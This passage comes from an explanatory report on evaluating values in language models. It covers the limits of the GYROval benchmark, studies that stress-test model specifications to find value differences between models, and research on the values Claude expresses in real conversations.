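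GYROval also has no human baseline. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts reviewed them, but no human respondents have answered them. We therefore don't know whether people who give secular survey answers choose the secular options, or whether 70% would be a high or low score for a Finn. The benchmark can be used to rank models, most reliably at the top and bottom of the ranking, but not to judge how close a model is to a culture.

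### Differences between models in open-ended use

The evidence that models differ outside questionnaires is stronger than the evidence that questionnaires detect those differences. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 user queries that set one legitimate principle against another. They drew the principles from model specifications, which are developers' descriptions of how a model should behave. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI gave free-form answers, and the researchers scored the values each answer expressed.

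The models showed distinct priorities, and Zhang and colleagues counted more than 70,000 cases in which their answers diverged significantly. The queries had no answer options, so a shared habit of choosing the last option can't explain this result. But the queries were designed to provoke disagreement, so the result shows that models can differ, not how often they do in everyday use.

*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, used 43,960 of these questions to rank values for each model and found that the rankings sometimes predicted behaviour in other situations, but not consistently. Answers to ten survey questions are further removed from ordinary use than tens of thousands of chat responses, so there is little reason to expect the survey answers to predict behaviour better.

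Real conversations would be a better criterion, and researchers have begun to collect them. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) identified 3,307 values in hundreds of thousands of conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Anthropic later reduced such lists to a few axes, including one from emotional warmth to rigour, and used them to compare Claude across models and languages. None of these studies gave the same models the ten map questions, which could show whether the model with the highest self-expression score also stands out in what it writes to users.
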